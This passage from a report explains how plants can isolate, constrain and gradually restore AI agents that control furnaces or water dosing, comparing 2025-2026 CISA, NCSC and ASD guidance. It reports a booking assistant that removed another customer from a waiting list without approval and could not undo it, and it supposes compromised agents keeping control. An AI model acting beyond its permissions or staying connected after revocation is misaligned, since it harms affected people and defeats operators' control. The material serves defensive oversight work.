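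The agent then gets its authority back gradually. The periods and limits below are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Receives furnace data but has no permission to send commands | One day with correct identification of the steel in the furnace |
| 2. Advisory mode | Sends setpoints, which the gateway records but does not forward | Three changes of steel, with every recommendation within 10 °C of the approved value |
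| 3. Limited control | Changes the setpoint by up to 10 °C from the approved value, at most once every 15 minutes, with an operator watching | One week without a refused command |
| 4. Normal control | Changes the setpoint every five minutes within new limits | |

The second stage counts changes of steel rather than days because the agent failed after such a change, and a week with only one kind of steel would not test the repair. The fourth stage also needs different limits from the original ones. The gateway accepted 1,250 °C because some steels need it, so it now has to identify the steel in the furnace from a separate source and apply the range for that steel. If it got this information from the agent, or from the schedule the agent uses, it could repeat the agent's mistake.

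Staff should rehearse the isolation between the second and third stages, while the fallback controller still runs the furnace. While the gateway records commands without forwarding them, staff remove the agent's permissions and note when the last command reaches the broker. In the AWS version, the last command should arrive within about 5 minutes. If commands are still arriving after 20 minutes, someone has missed a permission, a second copy of the agent or an open connection. Staff then test the gateway by closing it and trying to send a command through it.

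If the gateway rejects a command in the third stage, the agent goes back to advisory mode until staff know why. An internet outage during any stage should also leave the agent without control of the furnace until an operator readmits it, even if the link returns within a minute.

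## Official guidance on AI, isolation and fail-safes in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026, government agencies published four documents that cover much of what the furnace's staff needed: a fallback, a safe way to cut a connection and a way to restore service. Only one is about AI in industrial plants. None gives a numerical threshold for isolating an agent or a time limit for making that decision.

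### Who issued the guidance

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work on the principles for AI in operational technology (OT), dated 3 December 2025. Their partners were the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers a plant's connections to other networks, whether or not AI is involved. CISA, the FBI and the agencies of the other five countries contributed.

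*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) is a US guide that CISA wrote with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust means checking every request for access, on the assumption that an intruder is already inside the network.

ASD's ACSC wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers language-model agents in IT and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. However, NSA (2026) presents it as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, so some plants may also apply it to OT.

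CISA states that the AI principles are entirely voluntary. NCSC describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements", and the other two documents consist of recommendations. Unlike the EU's machinery rules, none of the four documents requires anyone to make isolation safe. A regulator could still make some of the advice mandatory, since NCSC notes that regulations may determine how companies in certain sectors connect their OT.

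### A way back from AI control

In the AI principles, CISA wants every process that uses AI to have a fail-safe mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a waterworks where a vendor's cloud agent sets the chlorine dose would keep a conventional controller ready. That controller could do the job, though less efficiently, by adding chlorine in proportion to the flow of water.

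CISA also tells owners to set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet limits for performance and safety. It does not explain how to choose these thresholds, but it does want owners to know how often the AI will raise false alarms or miss real problems, and how the false alarms compare with the base rate of real ones. Owners need this information to calculate a threshold.

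People must be able to intervene before a threshold is reached. If the AI only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If the AI rewrites control logic, the plant should require a person to step in at points based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. At the waterworks, the agent might need approval if a new dosing program could exceed the maximum dose, if a second chlorine sensor disagreed with the first, or if the works switched from river water to reservoir water. Operators also need practice checking the AI against other evidence, which CISA says includes their own senses.

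CISA warns that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new failure states. It wants operators to include these in both their functional safety procedures and their incident response plan, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. This makes sense because a single event may involve both a stolen password and a wrong chlorine dose, with different people responding to each. CISA does not list the failure states, but they could include an agent staying connected without sending actions, or a vendor switching to a substitute model.

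#### The warning about language models

CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. CISA uses "safety" here to mean physical safety.

The warning clearly covers a language model that decides whether to trip a heater, and it should also cover a model that decides whether its own isolation would be safe. How far it applies to ordinary control is less clear. Choosing a furnace setpoint within a narrow range may affect only fuel use, but choosing the cooling for a reactor like T2's is a safety decision, even if it is labelled optimisation in the software. A plant can apply the warning by asking what would happen if the model chose the worst value that the write gateway accepts. If people could be hurt,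 the model should not make the choice without an independent safeguard.

### Three ways to isolate a site

NCSC wants every plant to include an isolation plan in its business continuity plans. Systems with critical functions should, where possible, be able to run without outside services. NCSC also asks owners to record, before they add a connection, whether it would make isolation harder and whether staff have a tested manual procedure to follow if the connection is lost.

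Suppose the waterworks also sends its tank levels to a regional control room and lets a pump supplier log in to make repairs. The vendor then reports that someone has stolen the agent's credentials. The NCSC describes three forms of isolation.

1. Site isolation removes every external connection. It suits a site with weak security or a flat network, which has no internal barriers. Staff unplug cables or change network rules, but NCSC accepts rule changes only on a secure and up-to-date device. The control room loses the tank levels, and the pump supplier has to visit in person.
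2. Service-specific isolation cuts only the affected service. Staff remove the AI vendor's access, while the control room and the pump supplier keep theirs. This requires good internal barriers and access controls, set up in advance.
3. Site isolation with hardware-enforced communications cuts everything except the links that hardware protects. For example, a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, could keep sending the tank levels out. NCSC suggests extra checks that the data stay within their expected range.

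Norsk Hydro's response in 2019 was closest to the first of these, applied across the whole company. For a single suspect agent, the second is usually best because it disrupts the least, provided staff know every route the agent can use.

#### Connections that have to stay open

NCSC allows exemptions for data flows whose loss could create unsafe conditions or have a national impact, as long as technical controls such as data diodes protect them. An exemption works well for the tank levels, but not for the agent's own commands, because it would keep a compromised agent in control of the dose. A plant that would need to exempt its agent's commands needs a fallback controller before it can have a usable isolation plan.

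Companies with several sites also need a plan for isolating many of them at once, in case an attacker compromises a component they share. An AI agent could easily be such a component. If 20 waterworks use the same vendor's agent, all 20 may need to switch to their fallback at the same time, and a plan that depends on one travelling engineer would fail.

NCSC calls for regular tests to confirm that isolation works and does not disrupt services, but does not say how often to run them. In the zero trust guide, CISA recommends reviewing incident response plans at least every quarter and testing them at least once a year. It also recommends reviewing and testing them immediately after events that raise the risk, such as geopolitical tension or a natural disaster.

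### When isolation is the hazard

The zero trust guide offers the most direct official support for the concern that isolation can cause harm. In it, CISA warns that isolating or segmenting OT systems aggressively can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents or shutdowns. Security teams therefore have to work with operators to determine which functions can continue under isolation, and for how long. Like Parsons, CISA gives no example of such an incident.

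An incident response plan should define when and where to disconnect systems and name the people authorised in advance to do it. CISA gives two examples. If someone has compromised the safety network, shutting down the process early may limit the damage to lost money. If the compromise affects only an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the plant may keep running.

An agent with write access falls between these cases, and the guide does not say how to handle it. The advice on the safety network also needs care, because an intruder may have altered the SIS. The plant then can't rely on it to correct a mistake during the shutdown, so staff should prefer an orderly shutdown while the ordinary controls still work.

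CISA mentions "soft segmentation" as a less drastic first step, but describes it only as a carefully defined demarcation point within the network. For an agent, the write gateway is an obvious place for this point. The guide also recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The waterworks could then let the agent write only the dose setpoint, and later withdraw that permission without affecting the agent's readings.

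CISA's recovery advice can help undo an agent's edits to control logic. Staff should keep backups of the logic, startup values and other settings, test them regularly, and have licensed engineering software on site. Some of this software can compare a backup with the running program, which would show what the agent changed. The plant needs a backup from before the agent's first suspect edit, since the latest backup may already contain that edit.

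### Agents that stop and ask for help

ASD's ACSC recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, a language-model agent should not dose drinking water. The AI principles are more permissive. They advise limiting AI control without a human in the loop but do not rule it out. All six agencies behind the agent guidance also worked on the AI principles. The two documents are easier to reconcile if plants apply the stricter rule to language models and the looser one to specialised predictive models, whose behaviour is easier to test, though this is an interpretation that neither document states.

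By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the problem to a person. This is sensible for an agent that approves purchases, but at the waterworks the stop must also start the fallback controller, because heavy rain could make the river water dirtier while the agent waits for an answer.

ASD's ACSC also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. CISA is more cautious about automatic blocking in the zero trust guide, because blocking too much could interfere with operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes. Automatically switching the agent to advisory mode, with the fallback ready, would address both concerns.

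Another recommendation is to check an agent's permissions at every request, because an approval given at startup may be out of date. This would close the gap left by Microsoft's one-hour tokens. But ASD's ACSC wants a central service to make these decisions. If that service is in the cloud, an outage could block healthy agents at every site, which is a single point of failure of the sort NCSC tells owners to look for. A gateway that checks a local list avoids this.

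#### What a rollback can undo

Under the agent guidance, organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent must not make that decision. Developers should also make it possible to roll an agent back to a version known to behave well.

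Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not undo its physical effects. If the agent has set the dose too low, the earlier version may choose a better dose, but the poorly treated water is still in the tank or on its way to customers. For OT, the classification has to account for whether staff can reverse the physical effect, and by when.

In a July 2026 notice, Australia's ASD (2026) again called for ways to interrupt or halt agents and, where necessary, reverse their actions. In August, ASD (2026) pointed to a news report about an assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo the change. Although a gym can correct such a mistake by hand, the example shows that an agent may take a step it cannot undo during a task that nobody would have classified as risky.

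### The four documents compared

| | AI in OT | Connectivity | Zero trust in OT | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Operators and engineers, at set intervention points | A senior risk owner for each connection, with nobody named for the isolation itself | People authorised in advance, working with operators | Designers or operators choose what needs approval, and software may restrict the agent |
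| What staff cut | AI's control of the process | All external connections, or one service | Affected systems, or the link between OT and IT | Agent's permissions, or the agent itself |
| What must keep running | Critical operations, under conventional or manual control | Data flows whose loss would be unsafe or have a national impact | Functions agreed with operators, and emergency access | Part of the agent's work, where possible |
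| What staff test | AI system, first away from live equipment | Isolation plan, regularly | Response plan at least yearly, backups regularly | Agent, and the response to its compromise |
| How service returns | Restoration from backup to a known good state | Staff reconnect the service once they have reduced the risk | Restoration from tested backups | Return to a known good version |

The documents all recommend preparing for the loss of a system, limiting what each system can reach and keeping operators involved. The AI principles cover the fallback, the connectivity principles cover disconnection, and the zero trust guide adds named people and a test schedule.

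The guidance documents disagree about whether an outside system should give commands at all. The NCSC says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe OT equipment without being able to control it. A cloud agent that analyses readings and sends back setpoints both observes and controls. A plant could separate the two functions by giving the agent no direct control and having the write gateway accept or reject each setpoint. This follows the spirit of the advice, although a gateway that accepts nearly everything would add little separation.

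The advice on restoring service is the least detailed. None of the documents explains how steady the process should be before an isolated AI system is reconnected, or how much authority the system should have at first. ASD's ACSC recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases when a company first deploys it. A plant could repeat those phases after an incident, as in the furnace example.

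### Missing numbers and runtimes

General guidance is largely right to leave the specific numbers to each site, because processes differ. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alert, for example, would be far too long for some reactors, and staff there could gain false confidence if a government agency published such a number.

The defence is weaker for the method of finding the values, which can be the same everywhere. At the waterworks, chlorine needs time to kill germs, so the water spends 40 minutes in a tank before it leaves for customers. Suppose the agent sets the dose too low. A sensor detects this after 10 minutes, and closing the tank's outlet takes 5 minutes. The time left for a decision is

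$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{tank}} - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{close}} = 40 - 10 - 5 = 25 \text{ minutes}$$

Staff would have 105 minutes if the tank held the water for two hours, but none if it held it for 15 minutes, in which case the outlet would have to close automatically. Isolating the agent and starting the fallback controller would correct only the water that had not yet passed the dosing point, so the outlet must also close. These figures are invented. A real calculation would use the time water takes by the fastest route through the tank, because some water gets through sooner than average.

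The agencies could ask every site to write down these times and show that they fit, without prescribing any of them. Functional safety already works in a similar way. IEC 61508, a standard CISA cites for its definition of functional safety, sets numerical ranges for how reliable a safety function must be at each of four levels, and each site works out which level it needs.

Some useful numbers don't depend on the industrial process, such as the quarterly schedule for reviews and the yearly schedule for tests in the zero trust guide. Nor does the time an agent keeps its access after staff revoke it, since a one-hour token lasts an hour at both a waterworks and a steelworks. The guidance could recommend that owners measure this delay for each runtime, and that advice would stay useful even if cloud providers changed their defaults.

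None of the documents compares how isolation affects agents in different runtimes. Site isolation, for instance, would not stop an agent running in a container at the waterworks. Service-specific isolation could, if the plant's network has the necessary internal barriers.

NCSC advises starting connections from inside the OT network. The furnace's AWS version can do this, but in the Azure version the agent connects from outside. To follow the advice with Azure, the plant would have to put the broker in a separate buffer network, which outside systems can reach without reaching the controllers.

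CISA advises owners to ask vendors whether their products can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. It also wants contracts to state when AI features can be switched off, with the operator in control. These are good questions to ask before buying an agent, but staff can't learn from the answers what will still be running after they disconnect it.

The AI principles could have included an illustrative trigger, since they already contain a fictional case with numbers. In it, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth for collecting data and cut downtime by 25%. False alarms must be "rare", but the case gives no rate at which the company should stop relying on the AI.
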